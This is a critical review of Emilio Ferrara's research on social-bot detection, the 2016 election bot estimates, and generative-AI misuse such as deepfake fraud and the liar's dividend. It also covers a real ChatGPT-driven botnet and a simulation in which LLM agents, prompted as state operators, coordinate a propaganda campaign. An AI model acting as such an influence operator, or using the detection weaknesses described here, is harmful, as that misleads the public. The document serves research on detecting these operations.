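# Emilio Ferrara on social bots and the misuse of generative AI

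## Detecting social bots on real platforms

Emilio Ferrara is an Italian-American computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC). He has been a full professor there since 2022, in both the engineering school and the school of communication. He earned his doctorate at the University of Messina, worked at Indiana University, and joined USC's Information Sciences Institute in 2015. His field is computational social science, the study of human behaviour through large digital records. His early reputation rests mostly on his work distinguishing automated accounts on Twitter (now X) from those run by people.

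A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software that posts and interacts as a person would. In *The Rise of Social Bots*, Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2014) granted that many bots are benign and that nobody was sure how many there were. They worried about the others, especially their use in influence operations, which are organised campaigns to manipulate public opinion, often through accounts that hide who runs them. These bots were simple. The ready-made bot programs Ferrara inspected in 2016 could retweet by keyword, follow people and send automatic replies. They came before large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce new text, which can now write a bot's posts.

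### How BotOrNot works

Ferrara and his Indiana colleagues released BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, in May 2014. Anyone could enter the name of a Twitter account and get a bot score. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes how the system calculates that score.

1. Start with labelled accounts. The first version used about 15,000 known bots and 16,000 known humans. The bots came from an older project whose researchers had set up "honeypots", decoy accounts that attract spammers. For each account the team downloaded up to 200 recent tweets, plus up to 100 tweets by other people that mentioned it.
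2. Turn each account into numbers. There are more than 1,000 of these "features", in six groups. Network features describe who retweets and mentions whom. Profile features include the language and the age of the account, and a separate group covers the accounts it deals with (how many followers they have, for instance). Timing features record how often it tweets and how regular the gaps are. Content features count parts of speech, and sentiment features estimate the emotional tone.
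3. Train a classifier. BotOrNot uses a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes/no questions about the features, chosen because they separate the labelled bots from the labelled humans, and the forest pools the answers of all its trees.
4. Score new accounts. The output is a bot score between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much the account resembles the known bots. It is up to the user to decide where "human" stops and "bot" begins.

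Davis and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They added that 0.95 probably overstated how well the system worked by then, because the training accounts were old.

In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) had people label a new sample of 3,000 accounts, spread evenly over the range of bot scores. On these newer accounts, the old model's AUC fell to 0.85. Adding the new labels to the training data brought it back to 0.94. However, the labels were somewhat unreliable, since pairs of annotators agreed on 75% of accounts, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

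The same paper contains the best-known estimate of how many bots there were. The team scored about 14 million active English-language accounts and concluded that between 9% and 15% were bots. Twitter's own figure in 2014 was 5% to 8.5%. The team's range reflects different training examples of bots, not sampling error. A model trained only on the old honeypot bots gave 9%, while one trained only on the newly labelled accounts gave up to 15%. The estimate also calls for caution because the old model's accuracy was 86% when weighted by how common each score was among the 14 million accounts, which means its error rate of 14% was similar in size to the estimated share of bots.

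### The 2016 election study

In the week of the 2016 US presidential election, Ferrara published his most famous result in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, written with Alessandro Bessi, a visiting researcher at USC. They had collected 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million users by searching Twitter for 23 election-related hashtags and keywords between 16 September and 21 October, with two breaks for maintenance.

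They could not score all 2.8 million users because Twitter capped the number of requests, so they scored the 50,000 most active, who made up about 2% of the users but had written some 60% of the tweets. Using a cut-off of 0.5, they classified 7,183 of these as bots and 40,163 as humans, and left 2,654 undecided. From this sample, they estimated that at least 400,000 users, or roughly 15%, were bots, and that these bots had posted about 3.8 million tweets, or 19% of the conversation.

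The extrapolation is the weak part. It takes the share of bots among the most active 2% and applies it to the other 98%. But Bessi and Ferrara themselves list incessant posting as one of the strongest signs of a bot, in which case the most active accounts ought to contain *more* bots than the rest, and 400,000 is too high. The figure for tweets stands on firmer ground, since most of the tweets did come from accounts they had scored. Counting only those, the accounts labelled as bots wrote 2.3 million tweets, about 11% of the total. (All of this takes the classifier's labels at face value, which is the next problem.)

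Bessi and Ferrara also found that people seldom replied to the supposed bots, but retweeted them about as often as they retweeted other people. Among accounts with a clear allegiance, 1,867 bots supported Donald Trump and 590 supported Hillary Clinton, though Trump's supporters also outnumbered Clinton's among the humans.

The paper did not identify who ran the bots. Bessi and Ferrara wrote that it was "impossible to determine who operates such bots", and listed governments, parties, companies and rich individuals as candidates. Summaries of Ferrara's career sometimes wrongly credit the paper with investigating the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind a well-documented influence campaign in that election. Even after US prosecutors had indicted 13 Russians, Ferrara, in *How Twitter bots affected the US presidential campaign*, attributed the bots he had found only to "unseen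 groups with unknown agendas".

### False positives

A false positive is a human account wrongly labelled a bot. The damage from false positives is easy to underestimate when bots are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of humans, and that it is run on two groups of 1,000 accounts.

| | 100 of 1,000 are bots | 20 of 1,000 are bots |
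|---|---|---|
| Bots flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Humans flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Humans among those flagged | 33% | 73% |
| Apparent share of bots | 13.5% | 6.7% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. But in the second, humans outnumber bots by so much that most of the accounts it flags are people, and a researcher who counts the flags will report more than three times the true number of bots.

The real figures for Botometer were worse. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected its scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. They deliberately included easy cases: members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and openly declared bots. They then reweighted the sample so that 15% of it were bots, and applied a strict cut-off of 0.76, which an earlier study of German politics had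 used. Of the accounts scoring above the cut-off, 41% were human, and about 80% of the bots were missed. When they paired the German politicians with a set of mostly English-language bots, 76% of the flagged accounts were human. Over the three months, 27% of the newly collected bots scored above the cut-off on some days and below it on others, so a study's results could depend on the day it was run.

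Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, went further and argued that the whole way of counting bots is circular. Write x for the features of an account. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible should call the account a bot only when

p(Bot) × p(x | Bot) > (1 − p(Bot)) × p(x | Human).

Here p(x | Bot) is the probability of observing x if the account is a bot, p(x | Human) is the same probability for a person, and p(Bot) is the share of bots in the population. But p(Bot) is what the researcher wants to find out. Moving the cut-off amounts to assuming a different value for p(Bot). This would hardly matter if bots and humans had completely different scores, but many accounts fall in the middle.

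Gallwitz and Kreil then checked flagged accounts by hand, which very few people had done. The German study had reported that 9.9% of the parties' Twitter followers were bots. When they repeated it twenty months later with the same cut-off, they got 51.8%. They inspected 109 of those accounts and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted exactly once, which was enough for a near-maximum bot score. They also checked a study of vaccine tweets whose authors, unusually, had shared their list of almost 198,000 "bots". Of 121 that they could inspect, 116 were ordinary human accounts, many belonging to doctors and health researchers, and five were automated but harmless, such as a feed of job adverts. They also reported that Botometer had classed 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018, but only 0.4% a year later. They suspected that somebody had added those accounts to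 the training data.

They concluded that nobody had yet produced one credible example of a malicious social bot, and that studies based on Botometer had only ever studied Botometer's mistakes. The second claim fairly describes the two samples they checked, but those samples are not enough to support the first. Finding no malicious bots among 121 accounts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, which would be nearly 5,000 of the 198,000. Another 11 accounts in the sample had disappeared before anyone could look at them, and bots are likely to be found among disappeared accounts. Any bot that fooled the inspector would also have been counted as a person.

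The most convincing explanation for the high accuracy figures comes from Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), who show in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* that a classifier can score very well by learning how the data was collected. They tried to separate bots from humans in the standard collections of labelled accounts using very short decision trees. On one popular collection, a single yes/no question classified 98% of accounts correctly. One question that worked was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake", because the humans in that collection came from an old project on natural disasters. On the honeypot accounts that BotOrNot first learned from, a tree two questions deep reached 91%. It relied largely on the account's creation date, since most of the spam accounts were new when researchers caught them.

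If so, its accuracy should fall to near chance on data that somebody else collected, and it mostly did. Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on all but one of the collections and tested it on the one left out. On seven of the ten they tried, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on bots and on humans) was between 0.52 and 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. The three exceptions shared accounts or methods with the training data. Hays and colleagues did not test Botometer itself, and their forest used only a handful of basic counts, such as followers and tweets. But a related experiment that used every feature two collections had in common gave similar results.

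Kai-Cheng Yang, Ferrara and Filippo Menczer responded to the criticism in *Botometer 101* (2022), a tutorial for social scientists that also explains how to read a bot score. By then Botometer was on its fourth version, which trains a separate classifier for each kind of bot (spammers, fake followers and so on) and combines the results. They reported an AUC of 0.99 for it. Botometer's makers had already warned on the tool's website against choosing an arbitrary score and calling every account above it a bot. The advice is sound, but Bessi and Ferrara had used such a cut-off, 0.5, in 2016. Hays and colleagues attribute scores as high as 0.99 to the way the datasets were collected. They found that even within one type of bot, a few simple questions were enough to identify which collection an account had come from.

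Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accepted that the fourth version was better, and never thought the tool useless. They wanted researchers to check its output by hand. The guide *Social Bots* (2023) comes close to agreeing: where accuracy matters, it recommends labelling a batch of accounts from one's own topic and training a classifier on those, with Botometer as the next-best choice when that is not feasible. So there is not much left to argue about in principle. What remains is a large body of published estimates that nobody checked in this way, and the 15% from 2016 is one of them. (Bessi and Ferrara did look through a few hundred of the highest-scoring accounts, but only to make sure that they were not news agencies or party offices.)

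### Did it change any votes?

Even an accurate count of bots would not show that they changed anyone's mind. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and matched their answers to the posts in each person's feed. They started from accounts already tied to the Russian campaign, so they did not need bot scores or need to know whether software or a person wrote the posts.

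Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian posts. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent had about 4 Russian posts a day in their feed, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's views, in how polarised they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. Their estimate of the effect on Trump's vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

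This is good evidence that those posts had no large effect on the people who saw them, but weaker evidence about anything else. The study was observational, covered only Twitter, and left out Russian hacking. Its findings also don't cover the bots that Bessi and Ferrara counted, whose owners are unknown.

### From single bots to coordinated accounts

Much of the difficulty so far comes from trying to judge in isolation whether each account is automated. That may be the wrong question for influence operations, since paid humans can run them too, and many accounts mix automated and manual posting. More recent work at Ferrara's institute instead looks for coordinated accounts, which act together while appearing independent, whether they are automated or run by humans. The evidence for coordination is a similarity between accounts that chance and shared interests would not produce.

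*Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) applied this to posts on X about the 2024 US election. Using a detector that Luca Luceri, a computer scientist at the institute, had developed with colleagues, the researchers found a network of accounts that shared links to the same outside websites. The accounts pushed right-leaning messages through repetition and AI-generated images, and many of the sites were mock, duplicated or otherwise suspicious. Between May and July 2024, the network posted increasing numbers of links to the sites, and ordinary users' engagement with them also grew. This finding is much more concrete than a percentage of bots because others can inspect the accounts and sites. As in 2016, however, engagement does not show that users were persuaded.

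Methods for detecting coordination can also produce false positives. In 2023 a team led from Pennsylvania State University reported that thirteen states were interacting strategically in their online influence operations, with Russia apparently working with Iran, and Cuba with Venezuela. *Investigating State-Backed Information Operations* (Lee 2025) describes how Luceri and others at the institute checked this by adding a comparison group, which the earlier work had lacked, of ordinary users from the same regions who had discussed similar topics at the same time. The state-backed accounts replied to and retweeted each other, but ordinary people do that too, and compared with the ordinary users, the accounts showed no statistically significant sign of coordinating across borders. Luceri said the result demonstrated that no state coordinates with any other. That claim is too strong, because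 failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, but the result does remove the evidence for the original claim.

All of these methods need data from the platform, and in 2023 Twitter ended the free access that researchers had relied on. Scoring an account requires its recent tweets and mentions, so it became harder to produce new scores and to collect the hand-labelled samples needed to check them. Looking for coordination requires even more data, because researchers have to compare many accounts with one another and, if they follow the 2025 study, with a control group of ordinary users.

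## The essays on harmful uses of generative AI

Ferrara's research on bots depended on data from Twitter, but his essay *GenAI Against Humanity* (2023), posted that October, did not. It catalogues ways to misuse generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce new text, images, audio or video. A longer version, published as a survey article in the *Journal of Computational Social Science* (Ferrara, 2024), adds short sections on how the technology works and how the EU and China were regulating it.

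Ferrara accepts that people have always abused new technology and that doctored photographs are older than AI. He argues mainly that generative AI removes much of the expense and effort that deception used to require. Good forgeries were expensive, and a scammer had to research a victim before writing a convincing personal email. Now more people can attempt more kinds of deception, and Ferrara wants institutions to prepare before they do.

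### Three aims and four harms

The essay classifies misuse in a grid, by the wrongdoer's aim and by what is harmed. The aims are deception, propaganda and dishonesty. Deception is misleading a person or an organisation, for instance in a scam. Propaganda is promoting a political, ideological or commercial agenda, often by distorting facts. Dishonesty is hiding or misrepresenting the truth for gain. The harm can be to a person (through identity theft or defamation, say), to someone's finances or the wider economy, to the information people rely on, or to society and its infrastructure.

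Each of the twelve cells combines one aim with one harm. Impersonating someone with AI to steal their identity combines deception with harm to the person. A campaign of AI-written fake news combines propaganda with the manipulation of information. In a real case of deception that caused financial damage, the head of a British energy firm lost $243,000 in March 2019 after hearing a synthetic voice that sounded like his counterpart at the German parent company.

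Most of the other entries are hypothetical. Two tables list requests that anyone could type into a chatbot, such as a request for glowing reviews of an invented phone or for the quarterly accounts of an invented company. Ferrara describes the outputs but does not print them.

The categories in Ferrara's grid overlap. He files fake product reviews under deception, but they also fit his definition of dishonesty, which includes misrepresentation for competitive advantage. The table of harms also includes biased output from a badly tuned model, which may be unintentional. The grid is useful as a checklist but not for classifying real incidents, because two people could easily put the same incident in different cells.

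The most interesting entry concerns false alibis. Ferrara gives the example of asking a model to account for someone's whereabouts during a five-day conference in Boston. The model supplies an itinerary with invented events and conversations. This is a weak alibi by itself, since an investigator can ask the organisers, but it becomes more serious if the person can also produce matching photographs, receipts and messages. Inspecting those by eye might not help much. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, cites a large cross-country study in which people who tried to tell AI-generated media from human-made media often did no better than chance.

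In 2023 Ferrara, quoting an online article, used "plausible deniability" to describe false alibis of this kind. In his 2026 essay, the phrase refers to dismissing a *genuine* recording as fake, an idea that is much more important to the argument.

### The remedies

Ferrara presents a table that pairs eleven uses of generative AI with abuses. Cloned voices can recreate historical figures for a classroom or help someone run a scam. Synthetic medical scans can train students without exposing patients' records, or support a false insurance claim. He recommends weighing benefits against risks before deploying any system, but the table is little help with this because it includes no estimates of how often either outcome happens or how much it matters.

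He then lists six remedies. Proof of identity and authentication protocols would tie content or requests to a verified person or system. Audience disclaimers and content labels would mark AI-generated content for its audience. Watermarking would embed a signal in AI output so that software could recognise it. Provenance would give people a verifiable record of where a piece of content came from and how it was changed.

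Ferrara admits that most of these six measures would work only for "complying actors". That is a large concession, because the essay is about criminals and propagandists, who will not label their fakes and can choose tools that add no watermark. Some measures depend much less on the forger's cooperation, such as a newspaper attaching provenance to its own photographs or a bank requiring identity checks. The essay does not develop this distinction, and in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute two months later, Ferrara named mitigation as a gap in the research.

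### What the examples show

Ferrara collected no data for the essay, so he relies on examples and other people's research. A fake text produced by a model on request shows that someone could use the model to make one. Showing harm would also require evidence that someone did, that the text reached people, and that they believed it or acted on it. The closest thing to a measurement comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Its researchers found that in 2023 ChatGPT complied with about 80% of their requests to write up false narratives, but this doesn't show how readers responded to such texts.

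Some of the real cases are ordinary fraud. JPMorgan Chase bought a college financial aid platform that supposedly had 4.25 million customers, and later found that only 300,000 were real. The seller had allegedly hired a data scientist to invent most of the accounts. At Wells Fargo, employees opened at least 3.5 million accounts using existing customers' details without their consent. Ferrara cites both cases in a passage on how generative AI can scale up fake accounts. Both show a demand for fabricated customers, but they also show that people could already fabricate them by the million, which makes it less obvious that the cost of fabrication was holding fraud back.

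The abstract and conclusion also list AI-created malware among the topics discussed, but the body has no section on it. In the nearest entry, AI produces a fake technical-support guide with instructions to download malicious software, but does not create the software itself.

The later *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) draws on recorded cases, so it can show that people made and published such material, which a sample prompt cannot. Among the cases that misrepresented politicians, the most frequent target was the prime minister, Keir Starmer. AI-generated versions of him announced invented measures such as a tax on Christmas decorations and a ban on carrying hot drinks in public. They followed such a similar template that the researchers suspected an organised or copycat operation. The researchers could not assess whether the material had changed anyone's attitudes or behaviour.

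In *Charting the landscape of nefarious uses of generative artificial intelligence* (2025), Ferrara applied the same approach to election interference. He covers four threats: botnets, targeted misinformation, synthetic identities and deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered audio, images or video that depict people saying or doing things they did not. This time he reviewed the literature systematically, but the historical evidence is thin. His table of past operations has thirteen rows, all about elections before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and only two mention deepfakes. He also writes that "AI-generated botnets" played a significant role in the 2016 US election, citing his own study with Bessi. That study counted suspected bots of a much simpler kind and did not measure their influence on voters. Ferrara concedes that confirmed cases remain few and that "moral panic"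 may be shaping part of the debate. He still thinks the speed and scale of the technology justify preparing early, which is a reasonable case for precaution but not evidence that generative AI has swung an election.

### From separate fakes to synthetic reality

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), which the journal *Future Internet* published as a viewpoint with no new data, revises the picture. The 2023 essay had mostly listed separate fakes. Ferrara now worries more about fakes that support one another, and calls the result synthetic reality: an environment in which someone fabricates content, identities and interactions together, so that each makes the others more believable. (In 2023 he had used the phrase mainly for virtual-reality worlds.)

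He divides synthetic reality into four layers. A fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024, the best case in the essay, involves all of them:

- Content: the attackers assembled fake video and audio from publicly available recordings.
- Identity: the fakes showed particular senior colleagues, whom the victim recognised.
- Interaction: the victim joined what seemed to be a confidential video meeting with them, and then received follow-up instructions.
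- Institutions: familiar faces and voices were enough to get past the company's controls, and the victim authorised a series of large transfers. The company, the engineering firm Arup, lost about $25 million.

Ferrara is right that the number of people in the meeting matters. A fraud that needs several accomplices is expensive and risky, so an employee who sees several colleagues agree has some reason to feel reassured. But one attacker can use deepfakes to impersonate the whole group.

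Adding layers may not always make a deception more believable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI output that combines video, audio and text appears to be easier to detect than text or audio alone, perhaps because it has more places for mistakes to show. But people in detection studies usually know that some of the material is fake, whereas the victim in Hong Kong was trying to do a job.

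Ferrara then lists seven mechanisms that, in his view, make generative AI different from earlier tools of deception:

1. Cost collapse: people without special skills can make realistic fakes.
2. Scale: an attacker can produce thousands of variants and keep the ones that work.
3. Customisation: fakes can match the style of a particular institution or community.
4. Micro-targeting: different groups receive different false stories, so a correction may never reach the people who need it.
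5. Automated interaction: a chatbot can build up a victim's trust over a long conversation, which used to take human labour.
6. Limits of detection: detectors make mistakes, people can remove watermarks, and much genuine material has no provenance either.
7. Erosion of trust: people can dismiss authentic evidence as fake.

Erosion of trust is an odd item on the list, because the other six are supposed to explain it. The rest are plausible, and the case bank has examples of several. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, for instance, AI-generated phone calls imitated Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting, and regulators acted against the company that carried the calls as well as the content.

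Ferrara chose his cases to illustrate different mechanisms and describes them as "illustrative lower bounds". They show that each type of attack has happened, but not how common it is. The case bank finally covers malware, though not the kind he had promised in 2023. Attackers had uploaded AI models to a popular sharing site in files that ran malicious code when somebody loaded them.

### Would it be rational to distrust everything?

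Ferrara is concerned about both credulity (believing convincing fakes) and cynicism (believing nothing, including what is true). The paradox in his title is that a technology for making believable material could lead to cynicism. He argues that as fakes become common and hard to spot, societies may "rationally" move towards discounting digital evidence altogether. This would help anyone with something to hide, because a person caught on a genuine recording could claim that it is a deepfake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron had already named this benefit the "liar's dividend".

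*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a probability, which helps in judging how much distrust would be rational. Here is a simple version. Suppose that viewers cannot tell real recordings from fake ones by looking at them. There are g genuine recordings and f fakes, and a share s of the genuine ones carry a digital signature that forgers cannot copy. The chance that an unsigned recording is fake is then

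f / (f + g × (1 − s)).

With 90 genuine recordings, 10 fakes and no signatures, the chance that a given recording is fake is 10%. If the number of fakes grows to 90, the chance is 50%, and a denial is as likely to be true as false. So Ferrara is right that some discounting would be rational, though this does not justify discounting digital evidence altogether. The right discount depends on the share of fakes among recordings of a similar kind from a similar source, so many fakes from anonymous accounts are little reason to doubt a broadcaster with a good record. A witness or a matching document would also change the odds.

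Signatures protect the genuine recordings that carry them but make other genuine recordings easier to deny. Suppose 10 of 100 recordings are fake, as before, and the makers of 80% of the genuine ones sign them. Nobody can plausibly deny the signed recordings, but only 18 genuine ones are now unsigned, so the chance that an unsigned recording is fake rises from 10% to 36%. This harms people who cannot sign their recordings, such as a bystander who films a crime on an old phone. Ferrara has a similar worry about people who lack lawyers, specialised tools or verified identities.

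The essay also makes a weaker, economic version of the argument. Ferrara writes that as the cost of generating convincing evidence falls towards zero, the cost of verifying it goes "toward infinity". But verification sometimes stays cheap. In the Hong Kong case, ringing one of the colleagues on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud.

That phone call is an example of what Ferrara calls process-based trust, his main remedy for institutions. It means believing something because it came through a procedure that others can check, rather than because it looks or sounds authentic, which is artifact-based trust. A company might require confirmation through a separate channel and several approvals for any large payment, none of which depend on recognising a face or voice. A court might ask for a record of who has held a recording since it was made. This improves on most of the remedies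 from 2023 because it does not rely on the forger's cooperation. It helps less with leaked recordings, which seldom come through an official procedure and are the ones people are most tempted to deny falsely.

### Genuine material dismissed as fake

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the 2026 essay, but several studies bear on its central claim. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) describes experiments in which politicians facing a scandal falsely called the story misinformation. When the scandal was reported in writing, this gained them more support than apologising or staying silent, but it largely failed against video. It did not reduce people's general trust in the media. *Cry fake news and gain support*, a short summary of the research, adds that fact-checking could eliminate the gain.

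Video remained convincing and general trust did not fall, which seems to count against the paradox, but the researchers had finished by 2023, when convincing fake video was much rarer. If people discount evidence according to how easily someone could have faked it, we would expect text to lose credibility before video. Repeating the experiments now would be a good test of Ferrara's prediction. The test would have to allow for the fact that denials can also work by rallying a politician's supporters against the other side, which has little to do with AI.

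The best evidence of growing cynicism comes from *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), which compared people's judgements of audio clips in an online game with results from 2021. Players recognised fakes about as well as before (71.2% of the time, against 72.9%), but they more often mistook real speech for fake. One plausible explanation is that the fakes had improved and listeners had become more suspicious, and these changes roughly cancelled out on the fake clips. Consistent with this, players caught only 65.4% of the fakes from commercial systems and one newer type of speech model, compared with 74.9% of those from older types. The sample was self-selected and the clips were all in English. A game about spotting fakes also encourages suspicion, so the results may not apply to someone listening to the news.

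People also still tend to accept material as authentic. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites several studies that found this tendency, and the *International AI Safety Report* cites one in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time.

In an actual case from Sudan, a politician had limited success in dismissing a recording as AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines the tweet in which Mubarak Ardol made this claim, arguing that it had become easy to imitate anyone's voice, even a dead person's. Investigations showed that the recording was authentic. Most of the commenters who discussed the point rejected his claim because they thought AI could not yet produce the recording's inside jokes and local jargon. Fewer people seem to have believed Ardol's claim than were fooled by the real deepfakes in the same study.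 However, people who comment on a tweet are not typical of the public, and the commenters' argument about AI's limits gets weaker every year.

A denial may also help the person who makes it even when nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by claiming that someone cloned the audio. The claim can have procedural value without persuading the judges, presumably because the prosecution has to spend time and money answering it. If so, verification could become costly in the courts, as Ferrara fears, even if the public never becomes cynical.

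### Four predictions

Ferrara ends the 2026 essay by predicting four trends, which he says can be measured. He proposes some measures, including the share of widely seen media with verifiable provenance, the time corrections take, and the resources verification uses. The table shows how one might test each trend.

| Expected trend | A way to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| More reliance on authenticated channels for critical information | Track the share of widely seen media with provenance, and how often people check it | Publishers may add provenance that nobody looks at |
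| Slower corrections that reach fewer of the people who need them | For a sample of false stories, time how long a correction takes to reach those who saw the original | Only the platforms can see who saw what |
| More work for institutions that verify evidence | Record staff hours and costs per insurance claim, payment or court exhibit, including delays for honest people | New regulations can raise costs too |
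| More false claims that genuine evidence is fake | Take a fixed set of scandals involving recordings, count the denials, and check which recordings are genuine | Some denials are true, and some recordings are impossible to verify |

All four need a baseline from before generative AI became common, which Ferrara does not supply. He also does not say how large the changes should be or when to expect them, so almost any increase would count as support for his claims.

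Counting false denials may be the hardest of the four. In October 2026, the French president accused foreign political leaders of amplifying AI-generated imagery of riots in France, according to *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article that relies on the news agency AFP. He did not identify the images, so his claim cannot be checked.

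## Simulated AI campaigns, detection and effects on people

In his 2023 review *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, which he posted again in October 2026, Ferrara predicted that detectors relying on the text of posts would struggle, because language models would let bots write much as people do. He recommended adding other evidence, such as who interacts with whom, when accounts post, and whether the same patterns appear on several platforms.

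He also suggested filling simulated platforms with AI agents, which are language models set up to choose and carry out actions, such as posting or following, with little human direction. Researchers would know which agents were bots, so the simulations could supply the labelled examples that detectors need. (The risk is the one Hays and colleagues found in the standard collections of accounts. A classifier may learn the quirks of the simulation instead of learning what bots do.)

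*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes an early real case, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write posts and replies. When ChatGPT refused a request, the accounts sometimes posted the refusal, so Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase "as an ai language model". Most of the accounts they found this way probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. But some kept linking to the same three dubious news sites, and the researchers followed those links to the rest of the network, which they named fox8 after one of the sites. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and the sites urged visitors to install suspicious software. Gallwitz and Kreil had written in 2022 that nobody had yet produced a credible example of a malicious social bot, and fox8 is a good candidate for one.

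It also supported Ferrara's expectation about text. Botometer caught almost none of the accounts. OpenAI's detector of AI-written text did better on a test with equal numbers of fox8 accounts and humans, reaching an F1 of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, with recall, the share of bots that are flagged.) But when Yang and Menczer applied the same cut-off to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, the detector flagged 815 of them, or 41%. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short tweets caused many of the errors. For example, "thank you" and "amen" both scored above 60 out of 100, and the cut-off was 52.7.

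The accounts' behaviour as a group was more revealing. They followed one another in a dense and oddly even pattern, and any two of them were about twelve times as likely to exchange replies as two accounts from a comparison group of others that had posted the same phrase. Fox8 may not be typical, though, since the search could only find accounts whose operators had forgotten to filter out refusals.

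### Fifty agents on a simulated platform

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2026), Orlando, Ye and colleagues, including Ferrara and Luceri, studied whether AI agents could run an influence operation together. They built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, a freely downloadable model from Meta.

Ten agents were campaign operators, prompted to act as state-sponsored accounts that had to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with personas based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these users shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them. In each of 50 rounds, the agents saw up to 100 posts, half of them from accounts they followed, and could post, comment, re-share, follow others or stay silent.

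The team ran the simulation ten times in each of three conditions:

- Shared goal: the operators knew the aim of the campaign but not who else was working on it.
- Known teammates: the prompt also named the other operators.
- Collective planning: every five rounds, the operators also reviewed how their posts had performed, and each proposed three tactics. A separate agent counted the proposals and sent back the five most popular.

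Two of the measures need explaining. Re-share similarity is the extent to which two agents re-share the same posts. Each agent gets a list of numbers, one per post, with more weight on posts that few agents re-shared. For two such lists a and b,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

which is 0 if the agents have no re-shared posts in common and 1 if their patterns match perfectly. Audience diversity is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so a low value means that a few ordinary agents supplied most of an operator's audience.

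| | Shared goal | Known teammates | Collective planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to one another | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Re-share similarity among operators (ordinary agents: 0.11) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares per operator post from ordinary agents | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments per operator post from ordinary agents | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Audience diversity | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

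On several measures, naming the teammates worked almost as well as letting them plan. Orlando and colleagues treat this as their most striking result and conclude that revealing who the allies are is enough to produce coordination. But agents in the second condition were also ordered to coordinate actively with the operators on the list, and their prompt included the sentence "Coordination is not optional". The result therefore shows that agents can follow an instruction to work together without holding meetings, which is useful to know but less surprising than coordination arising from a list of names.

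Operators already coordinated closely when they knew only the goal, with 83% of their re-shares going to other operators' posts. Random choice would have produced about 18%, since 9 of the other 49 agents were operators. The operators could do this without recognising each other, because they had orders to spread a hashtag and so re-shared posts containing it. At the start, only operators knew the hashtag.

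The simulated public responded more modestly. Ordinary agents re-shared operators' posts 59% more often under collective planning than under a shared goal, but they commented no more, and the audience became no more diverse. These figures are identical to those in the preprint, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), which had only three runs per condition. Most of the operators' figures shifted slightly when the team went from three runs to ten (the preprint has 82%, 96% and 94% in the first row), so the figures for the public probably still come from the original three.

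A bigger limitation is that the same language model wrote the propaganda and played the people reading it. When an agent with a sympathetic persona passes on the hashtag, we learn how Llama portrays such a person, but not whether a real person would pass it on or change their mind about the candidate.

The team checked the results with 500 agents, 100 of them operators, over 300 rounds. To keep the computing manageable, each agent had only a 4% chance of acting in any round. Re-share similarity was 0.28, 0.32 and 0.40, in the same order as before. This eases the concern that ten operators had simply run out of accounts to interact with. But operators still made up a fifth of the population, far more than in a real campaign, and the simulated platform had no moderators to suspend them. The choice of model also mattered, as several smaller models often failed to produce sensible campaign posts.

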